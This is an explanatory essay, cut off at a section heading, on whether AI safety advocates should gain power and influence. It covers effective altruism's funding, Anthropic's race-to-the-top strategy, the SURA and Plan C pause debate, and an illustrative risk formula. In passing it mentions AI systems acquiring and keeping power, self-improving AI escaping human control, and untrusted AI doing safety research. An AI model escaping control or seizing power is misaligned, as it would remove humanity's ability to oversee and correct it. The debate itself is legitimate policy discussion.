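# Whether AI safety advocates should seek power and influence to reduce risk

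## Who AI safety advocates are and what seeking power means

AI safety advocates are people and organizations that work mainly to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from killing a large part of humanity or permanently taking control from it. Catastrophic risk is the chance of either happening. Some advocates want governments to halt the development of more capable systems. Others work for the companies that build those systems, and a few run such companies.

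To reduce the risk from AI, advocates have founded AI companies, taken jobs in others, sat on boards, entered government and funded election campaigns. These are all forms of influence-seeking, which means deliberately acquiring money, posts, votes or access to change decisions about AI. Advocates have never agreed on whether it works. Some think that people who worry about AI have to be involved where others build it. Others answer that those who got involved have mostly helped to build it faster, and have become a concentrated power that needs watching like any other.

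### What advocates fear

Developers train AI systems on enormous quantities of data rather than writing out their behavior rule by rule. They can test how a system behaves, but they have no dependable way to guarantee that a system much more capable than they are would keep pursuing the goals they intended. Researchers call this the alignment problem. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic about it. KPBS (2025) reported that he thinks time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

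In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) warned of dangers besides loss of control. Small groups could use AI to make biological and cyber weapons, and states could use it to impose totalitarianism worldwide. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that sells the technology he warned about.

These fears are no longer marginal. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Its signers included Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By September 2026, 63% of Americans believed that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan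 and Forlini, 2026).

### Effective altruism, its main funder and the companies

Much of the money and staff behind AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Nolan and Forlini trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement focused at first on extreme poverty. It later turned to AI because of the argument that human extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all the lives that might have followed, so even a modest reduction in its probability could be worth a great deal.

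The movement's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. It was slow to come round to AI. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and AI risk became an official focus of its grants only in 2016. It has since moved more than $530 million to the cause, by the count of Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*. (Justen works at a center for AI journalism that Coefficient Giving funds, and discloses it.)

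Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. The computing power costs so much that universities have largely stopped doing this work. People worried about AI helped start all three companies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel gave them their first major investment within weeks. Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015. According to Justen, they wanted to keep Hassabis from creating an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work). In 2021, seven senior OpenAI staff, who reportedly did not trust its leaders to take safety seriously enough, left and started Anthropic.

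### The factions

AI safety advocates now argue most about a distinction drawn by Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark (2025) sorted advocates by their attitude to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Some want to "race to superintelligence safely" because they think competition between companies, or with China, makes superintelligence inevitable, and they want their own company or country to build it. The others oppose a race because they expect it to end in extinction, or in tyranny by whoever wins. Tegmark observed that people who favor a safe race tend to support voluntary commitments by companies, while people who oppose the race tend to support binding standards like those medicines must meet before sale.

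His evidence was two public statements. Both sides signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Tegmark personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign, and none did.

That is good evidence about chief executives, but the division fits everyone else less neatly, as the replies to Tegmark's post show. One respondent, who fit neither description, favored working hard for global coordination, preparing for a world in which it fails, and not expecting a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and a ban would probably drive the work into secrecy. Another respondent had once believed in building superintelligence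 "before someone evil" but gave that up on realizing how hard alignment is. Several disliked being asked to pick a side, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a separate reply, rejected the two-camp framing as counterproductive. Those who want a halt are also divided. PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI all campaign for a moratorium, but they differ on what should happen once the world has one.

Many people close to Yudkowsky see Anthropic as one more company advancing a technology that could wreck the world, and as hypocritical because it talks so much about safety. People around Coefficient Giving more often see it as a cautious competitor whose research and example might prevent disaster. Coefficient Giving and Anthropic have close ties. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and his stake, since moved into a separate nonprofit vehicle, grew to more than $500 million. Karnofsky, whose wife Daniela Amodei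 co-founded the company, joined its staff in January 2025. An Effective Altruism Forum post that shared Tegmark's essay went further, claiming that most of effective altruism's money, power and influence supports the safe race. Its author, a disillusioned member of the movement, gave no tally to support this, but the investments and job moves that Justen lists suggest the same.

Advocates also share the field with people who do not accept their priorities. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted six groups in American AI politics, of which AI safety is one:

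- The Tech Right, with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, wants fast development and a single light federal law in place of state rules.
- AI ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased systems, and many of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction.
- AI populists, who draw on unions and Democratic donors, think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology itself.
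- MAGA populists distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious values.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Alliances among these groups shift with the issue. Campaign trackers, for instance, group AI safety and AI populist money together as "pro-safety", although many populists would object to an election fund financed by an AI company.

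### Four kinds of power

People arguing about whether advocates should seek power often mean different things by "seeking power". Four of these are worth distinguishing because they work differently and people object to them for different reasons.

**Formal authority** is the right to make a decision under an institution's rules, such as a vote on a board or a public office. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had it as a director of Anthropic until 2024. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gained some as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Formal authority binds people who disagree with the decision, so critics fairly ask who conferred it and who can take it away. It also depends on other people's willingness to comply. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, but he was reinstated within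 days after most employees threatened to quit.

**Resources** are money, computing power and staff. The standard example from philanthropy is Coefficient Giving's $530 million, but AI companies now have far more. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public, roughly 150 times as much. However, a foundation can spend its whole AI budget on reducing risk, whereas a listed company must also satisfy investors, serve customers and fund research to keep up with competitors. Anthropic's billions count as influence for safety only to the extent that its leaders can and do use them to reduce risk.

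**Access** means that decision-makers consult you, but you have no vote. In 2023 Politico investigated a network of AI advisers in Washington funded by billionaire philanthropy, under a headline that described them as taking over the city. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on that investigation, complained that most of the key players held several roles and had links to more than one influence group. "Took over" is strong language for people who could only advise. But access attracts more suspicion than its formal weight would suggest, because an adviser who drafts the options can shape a decision a good deal without voters being likely to notice.

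**Persuasion** means changing what the public or an elite believes. Soares and Yudkowsky's book is an attempt at it, as was the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked every AI lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs did not pause. Persuasion raises the fewest objections of the four because readers can always decline to be persuaded. Its effect is also hard to measure. Public alarm about AI has grown, but so have worries about jobs and electricity bills, and nobody can say with confidence how much of the change advocates caused.

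People can use each kind of power to gain another. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political nonprofit, and the network around that group backed Scott Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November 2026. The company's money thus helped give formal authority to a politician whom it does not control but who has reason to listen to it.

### Why the question divides the movement

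Members of environmental groups and trade unions seldom worry about seeking influence, but it poses a particular difficulty for AI safety advocates, because unchecked power is one of their main fears. They warn that an AI might acquire power and keep it, and they give similar warnings about governments and companies, as in *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, an essay on the future of effective altruism, names the concentration of power in human hands as a neglected problem that the movement should take up.

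Amodei extends the warning to his own industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him describing AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centers, have the expertise and reach many millions of users every day. He wrote that the governance of such companies "deserves a lot of scrutiny". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic says the same about itself. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, and called both among the AI safety movement's most influential donors. Ten months after Amodei's warning, Anthropic's stock market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion.

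Defenders see no contradiction, arguing that if someone is going to hold this power, it should be people who are afraid of it and ask for rules. Opponents doubt that these people will stay afraid once they hold it. Jacob Coxon spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported Coxon saying that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign rivals than about safety. One resignation proves little about two large companies, but Coxon had firsthand experience of both. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, concluded more broadly that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies to lead the opposition to them.

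Part of the disagreement is about consent. A signatory of the 2023 statement declined to sign the 2025 one because it demanded public support, arguing that free speech and free markets exist because elites defended them against popular instinct. Another respondent to Tegmark objected to the race itself, arguing that it could end only with the winner, or the winner's AI, holding total power over humanity. The first argument could justify a small, well-informed group steering AI on everyone's behalf, but under the second, that group is part of the danger even if it means well.

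A less prominent worry is that influence changes the movement's character. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes people who used to call themselves effective altruists but now say only that they work on AI safety. They dropped the moral language because it gets in the way of building political alliances, and the essay warns that this is dangerous. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), the researcher Richard Ngo had already observed that the community is "structurally power-seeking", whatever its motives.

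Outsiders also see safety advocates as seeking power. Schneier's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* includes those who talk about safety. Nolan and Forlini reported that the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, has attacked effective altruism for rhetoric used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth's government has resisted AI regulation and has reason to discredit those who advocate it. Still, his accusation would have made no sense ten years ago, when the movement had little power.

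### Turning points

- **2017:** Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joins OpenAI's board.
- **2021:** Seven senior OpenAI staff leave and found Anthropic.
- **November 11, 2022:** The cryptocurrency exchange FTX files for bankruptcy; Longterm Wiki describes its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a major backer of effective altruism.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose links to effective altruism the journalist Garrison Lovely later examined, dismisses Altman, who returns within days.
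- **November 3, 2026:** The US holds midterm elections, in which AI-focused political committees spend $72.3 million by Gage's count.
- **November 19, 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange after the largest initial public offering in history.

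## The argument that gaining influence lowers the risk

The case for seeking influence rests on four premises:

1. A small number of people will make the decisions that determine whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe.
2. Their decisions will depend on who they are as well as on the pressures around them.
3. People who worry about catastrophic risk would decide better than whoever would otherwise hold the same posts.
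4. The good they do in those posts will exceed the harm they do in getting there.

Each of the four premises could be false, but anyone who accepts them all has a reason to take a job even at a company whose product frightens them, because refusing it leaves the decision to someone worse.

The decisive posts will belong to a few people only if few developers reach dangerous capabilities at about the same time. If many do, a careful company can decide only for itself. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) expected Anthropic to be less than a month ahead when its lead mattered. Governments might also take over the decisions, and advocates who had spent a decade getting into companies would then not be in a position to make them.

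It makes no difference who holds a post if competition, investors and the law would push anyone in it to the same choice. A chief executive who has to match rivals' releases to pay for the next model has little room to be cautious, even if they sincerely want to be.

Whether people worried about AI risk would make better decisions depends on who would otherwise have the job. Economists and effective altruists call the difference a person makes, compared with what would have happened otherwise, counterfactual impact. The next candidate may be worried too. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so a worried researcher who turned down a job there would often have left it to another worried researcher. The same person might make more difference at a company where few colleagues shared the worry, if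 those colleagues were willing to listen.

Better decisions must also be good enough to lower the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic looks great to people who think the technical problems are hard but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that. Replacing one builder with another changes little if AI would be safe, or lethal, no matter who builds it.

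The main drawback of gaining influence is that it speeds up the race to build AGI. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* argued that the front-runners had all been AI safety companies, and that ChatGPT had drawn billions into the field from people who would otherwise have ignored it. The commenter also cited a Peking University professor who had just urged a Communist Party conference to commit fully to beating the United States to AGI. Investors would surely have funded AI eventually, but nobody knows how much later.

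### The premises as a formula

The argument can be written as a sum:

**V = (p × Δ) − c − (d × L)**

V is the expected reduction in catastrophic risk, in percentage points. The chance that the job matters is p, and Δ is how much lower the risk would then be with this person in the post than with the likely replacement. The extra risk from added competition is c. The chance that the person's judgment drifts in the job is d, and L is how much that drift would add to the risk. If they drift until they decide exactly as the replacement would have, the whole benefit is lost, so L equals p × Δ.

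Suppose, using invented numbers, that some advocates are considering starting an AI company. They see a 20% chance that the company will face a decisive choice, and think it would then cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points compared with the company that would otherwise be in its place. The expected reduction is 1 point. Their entry makes everyone hurry, which adds 0.4 points of risk. There is also a 30% chance that they drift from their goals and lose the benefit, which takes 0.3 points off the expected reduction. Overall, starting the company lowers the risk by 0.3 points.

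Changing one input at a time shows how far each can move before the venture does harm:

| Input | Starting value | The venture does harm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the post matters | 20% | below about 11% |
| Improvement over the replacement | 5 points | below about 2.9 points |
| Added risk from competition | 0.4 points | above 0.7 points |
| Chance of drift | 30% | above 60% |

A critic who estimates that competition adds 0.8 points of risk instead of 0.4 finds that entering the race raises risk by 0.1 points overall, and concludes that the same people with the same intentions should stay out. The added risk from competition deserves the most attention because it begins as soon as the company enters the race, while the benefit comes only in the one case in five where the post matters.

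Drift can also make a company more harmful than the replacement. This could happen if regulators trust the company for its reputation and its leaders then become reckless. If the leaders end up worse than the replacement by as much as they had hoped to be better, L is 2 points, drift reduces the benefit by 0.6, and the venture's net benefit is zero.

Nobody can measure any of these inputs, and the people who estimate them are usually the ones who would get the job. Two people can still use the formula to find out where they disagree, but not to determine who is right.

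### Karnofsky's argument about withdrawal

Holden Karnofsky thinks the added competition does little harm. In July 2025, six months after he joined Anthropic, he told the podcast host Wiblin that people who consider it unethical to work at an AI company misunderstand the race. He said they picture a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by going ahead. Karnofsky agrees that going ahead would be wrong then, much as littering is.

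Karnofsky denies that AI is such a situation, because many of the competitors don't want to slow down. Some of them don't believe in the risks. Others, he suspects, would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. These competitors would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. He expects that even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, there would be only "a slight slowing down".

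He accepts that withdrawing would slow AI a little, because fewer skilled people would be working on it, and he would welcome that. But he thinks the loss of cautious people at the frontier would outweigh this benefit, because a competitive company can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, and it can study its own powerful models and publish what it finds. It can also attract recruits by behaving responsibly, so that rivals have to compete on responsibility too.

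The weak point is Karnofsky's claim that removing everyone motivated by safety would slow AI progress only slightly. He also told Wiblin that many people think Anthropic has the best models in the world. If people motivated by safety built the best models, they probably account for a good deal of the progress at the frontier, and removing them all should slow it noticeably. Karnofsky answers that the remaining companies would absorb the capital and much of the talent. That seems likely for the capital but less clear for the talent, since the hypothetical removes the people who know how to do the work.

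Karnofsky's claim about what rivals want is also dated. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman voiced support for pacing development and for more cooperation across the industry. Amodei published a plan for a slowdown coordinated among companies and countries, and both men's companies agreed to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Other technology leaders resented the suggestion that they could not ensure safety on their own. It is easy to say that one would like to slow down, and OpenAI released a new model, GPT-6 Astra, at about the same time. But if Altman and Amodei mean it, the race between their companies is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky allowed. His argument still holds for competitors who do not want a slowdown on any terms.

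Karnofsky volunteered that his marriage keeps him from being neutral. He said this was partly why he joined, because a nonprofit's main asset is its neutrality and nobody would have believed he was neutral.

### Other ways to reduce the risk

Anyone arguing for taking posts also has to show that it would reduce risk more than other careers the same people could pursue. Karnofsky sees no way to get risk to a low level without government policy.

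Some advocates campaign for capability restraint, which means slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI, by agreement or by law. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has long complained that her colleagues dismiss the idea without examining it. Matuschak, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarized an earlier essay by Grace, which contrasted the enormous ambition of people who build AI with the timidity of people who might slow it. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026), Grace argued that regulating too much would do very little harm compared with regulating too little. She also thought that a world that had halted AI would probably restart it before a very long time had passed, because people don't forget about something that valuable.

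A binding halt applies to its supporters as well as everyone else, so nobody has to judge which developer is the most careful. However, it is difficult to enforce. Amodei's slowdown plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments, and he acknowledged that getting China to cooperate would be hard.

Other advocates try to persuade the public. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that attention to AI risk surged within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He helped cause this surge by giving up his post, but chief executives were calling for a slowdown in the same week, so his resignation doesn't explain all of it.

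Turning attention into policy is slower. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll taken after the November midterms in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more of them named other issues, such as the cost of living. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely because the Democrats won so heavily. Advocates may owe that opening mainly to people who voted on other issues.

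Street campaigns have stayed small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, attended a San Francisco protest in March 2026. Some advocates would rather not mobilize the wider public because they fear unpredictable results. Grace thinks this fear is exaggerated.

A third group of advocates tries to establish outside scrutiny of AI developers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described a draft US law by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require frontier developers to hire licensed auditors for regular inspections. Audits reduce the need to get the right person into the right job, since they apply to careful and careless executives alike. But they require auditors who understand the systems and a legislature willing to pass the bill, and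 the article's title suggests the bill may not pass.

Outsiders can also put pressure on companies directly. Karnofsky's favorite precedent is the work of farm animal welfare campaigners, funded by Open Philanthropy, who persuaded grocers and fast food chains to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Sometimes ten protesters were enough. Companies kept perhaps half of the pledges or a little more, and he says this was probably the most successful program that Open Philanthropy ever funded. The campaigners held no seats in these companies. But their demand cost the companies little, and an AI company might not give way to similar pressure over its next model.

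### Stopping or leading

In the autumn of 2026, AI safety advocates argued publicly over whether people worried about AI should stop building it or help the most responsible developer stay ahead.

Much of the argument concerned a strategy known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Under SURA, an employee resigns at once and tells the media and governments why, and a company halts its own work without waiting for anyone else. In his essay "Against SURA", Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, wanted to keep open an option he called Plan C. Under Plan C, companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

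For Alexander this is a fallback. In a reply to critics, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he gave his first choice as a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second as a pause among the companies most serious about alignment. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) therefore found the practical differences smaller than they first appear, but he still rejected Alexander's essay. He argued that someone helping to build a thing that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to.

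The strength of Plan C as a reason to seek influence depends on how long a lead the careful companies have. CA23 expects a lead of less than a month, which is all the time they would have for the work meant to prevent catastrophe. That time may be more useful than it seems, since Karnofsky has suggested that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield "millions of person-years" of research. But AI systems would be doing that research, and it would not yet be clear whether they could be trusted.

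Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of stopping. Irving proposed that one frontier company stop capability research, on terms it defines for itself, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. The company would resume if others did not follow. Such a pause would test Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would cheer and speed up. If he were right, the company would have lost some time.

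Irving also disputed the idea that a company would more readily promise to pause on the condition that others did too. To keep that promise, it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors were doing and why, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses unconditionally has less to interpret, at least at first.

The dispute reached the newspapers when Anthropic went public. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement on November 18, the day before the shares began trading. According to the statement, Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement soon had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows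 consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", though he didn't say how many. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company has sought to create a "race to the top", by which it means competing at the frontier while making rivals compete on safety too.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one can do so more safely than the competition. He was confident that anyone who tries takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make building it seem necessary. A defender of Plan C could fully accept that duty, but it would then be fair to ask how much of a leading company's effort goes into ending the race and how much into winning it.

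### When every group thinks it is the most careful

Even if the formula gives one group the right answer, it can mislead several groups that use it at once. Advocates of a safe race reason that superintelligence is coming anyway, so it would be better for their own company or country to build it. Any developer in any country can sincerely make the same argument.

Suppose three groups each go through the invented example above, and each expects to lower the risk by 0.3 points. Each assumes that if it stayed out, someone reckless would take its place. In fact, its place would go to one of the other two groups, which are nearly as careful, so the improvement over the replacement is perhaps 1 point instead of 5. After allowing for drift, each group lowers the risk by 0.14 points but raises it by 0.4 points by making the others hurry. Together they raise the risk by almost 0.8 points, though each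 believes it is helping. None of them has to want power for its own sake, which is also true of what Ngo calls structural power-seeking.

The industry's history looks uncomfortably like this. OpenAI's founders did not trust Hassabis with AGI, and Anthropic's founders reportedly did not trust OpenAI.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this the center of his case against Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). He compared Plan C with an openly jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur and concluded that, despite the difference in tone, they are the same plan: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should reach it before the bad guys do.

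Buterin then used Alexander's own earlier writing to argue against him. In the 2010s Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work as well for bad people as for good ones, from asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which favor whoever is right. Buterin argued that building AI faster is a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for a group that is careful and for one that only thinks it is. His test, which he traces to the Golden Rule and Kant, is whether a way of acting would make the world better if everyone acted that way toward each other, and he thinks racing fails it.

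Karnofsky accepts that kind of test for littering but not for AI, because his decision to stay out would not lead many others to stay out. In Wiblin's interview he compared the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where a person who tries to kill the tigers has not betrayed an agreement with them. This is a good answer when the rival has no fear of AI and would race in any case, but a poor one when the rival also fears AI, has read the same essays, and describes Karnofsky's employer as the threat.

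Alexander's second choice is for companies that say they fear AI to at least stop racing one another. He conceded to Buterin that they might fail. In November 2026, two months after Amodei and Altman both endorsed a coordinated slowdown, Irving still described a pause by either of their companies as hypothetical.

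## Founding a company in order to steer the industry

Anthropic's founders made a real choice like the one in the invented example. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group that left OpenAI in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology, and some said that personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also played a part. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

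The company's early account of itself was more modest. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic gave its motto as "show, don't tell" and emphasized the safety research it was releasing for others to use. It reasoned that the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers needed large models to study. It also wrote that it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and at first kept it for research.

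### How the race to the top works

Dario Amodei calls the strategy a race to the top. Anthropic builds models as capable as anyone's, because the leading developers get the most attention from researchers, customers and officials. It sells those models with safeguards to show that caution doesn't ruin a business. Rivals then copy the safeguards, partly because Anthropic publishes its methods and partly because they would otherwise lose staff and customers. Commercial success also gets officials to listen when the company argues for laws that bind developers who would never adopt safeguards voluntarily.

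Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denied that this strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he acknowledged "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to pull the others up and also accelerates the field by leading. He thinks the strategy would still work for a company that wasn't in front, but less powerfully.

### Reaching the frontier

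Anthropic has reached the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the state of the art. In February 2026 it had a new class of models, Mythos, that Amodei believes put it several months ahead.

Critics and employees disagree about whether Anthropic had promised not to do this. Mikhail Samin, who compiled a long list of assurances that the company allegedly abandoned, wrote that Amodei gave early investors and recruits the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood it that way, as did Nishad Singh, an executive at FTX, which also invested early. A third person recalled a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 about a more specific policy, under which Anthropic would train the best models it could but release only the second-best. Some employees replied that holding back had been a priority at the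 time but never a commitment. One said they never got the impression that the company would hold back when they looked into it before joining. The evidence for a promise consists of people's memories of conversations, but three people came away with roughly the same understanding, so it is hard to attribute to one listener's mistake.

Another critic calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" and traces the damage to their years at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In January 2020 he and several future co-founders published a paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. The critic thinks competitors learned from it where to invest. Amodei's circle had justified scaling partly by arguing that someone else would soon do it anyway. The critic disputes this, citing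 the journalist Karen Hao, who found that Google's leaders and Chinese companies invested heavily in such models only after ChatGPT appeared. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Hao's reporting is good evidence that the acceleration was not inevitable. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic, because most of the acceleration it describes happened before the company had a product, and others at OpenAI, including Altman, also wanted to scale. The critic concedes that the essay is not a balanced analysis. Hao's reporting does damage the founders' claim to good judgment about when speeding up is safe. A defender of the Claude 3 release argued that a model slightly better on selected tests than the year-old GPT-4 would do little to accelerate AI development. That argument fit Anthropic in 2024 better than it would fit a company with a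 lead of several months.

### Showing that safeguards are compatible with sales

The best-documented example is Mythos. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had the Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a good part of its several-month lead because of the delay. He also said that the company's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

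Investors still valued the company at more than a trillion dollars, so safeguards on this scale are compatible with commercial success. It is less clear how much the Mythos delay improved safety. In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had about eight months between the first Mythos models and a comparable one from a developer that Anthropic doesn't control.

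A company's belief in its own commitment to safety may also help its business, which should worry people who care about safety. Thompson (2026) argued in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that this belief gives Anthropic license to favor its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. A company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can see almost any gain in market share as good for safety.

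### What rivals copied

Amodei's evidence that rivals copy Anthropic comes from hiring. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this. That is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce. But Amodei has a strong motive to believe it, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

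There are public examples too. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training or releasing more capable models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both agreed to admit outside evaluators, which may be another example. Pressure from governments and customers may also have influenced Anthropic's rivals. Still, CA23, who rejects Anthropic's strategy, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, which is stronger evidence than the same claim from Anthropic would be.

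Other companies have not always followed Anthropic's lead. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI was dropping its support for export controls on AI chips while Anthropic continued to support them.

### Changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has also loosened the policy that others copied. Samin complained that successive versions dropped commitments to plan for pauses and to define each level of safeguards before training models at the level below. The third version went further and dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also has a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI described as weaker, with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Internal use matters because a company can use a dangerous model for AI research without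 ever selling it.

Amodei defends both changes because the company needs flexibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone, but it also weakens the race to the top, which depends on one company accepting a restriction before its rivals do. If Anthropic gives up a commitment because others haven't matched it, its rivals have less reason to match the next one.

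Samin's deeper question is how Anthropic would know that it should stop. In 2023 the company said it should act as if alignment might be very hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that developers would have no way to control the technology. He was citing a lack of evidence of danger, which is not the evidence of safety that the 2023 pledge required. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he didn't say what would persuade it.

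Much of this disagreement is about probabilities. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* estimated a 15% chance that making superintelligence safe requires a pause of ten years or more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that this was the right thing to argue about but put the chance at about 5%. The author admitted that at that figure it would be hard to say whether a long pause mattered more than preventing catastrophic misuse, but suspects that people at Anthropic have biased reasons for choosing the lower number. One commenter believed that Anthropic's leaders, who decide whether to stop, were less worried than opinionated members of its alignment team, who are best placed to see trouble.

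### Using commercial weight in policy

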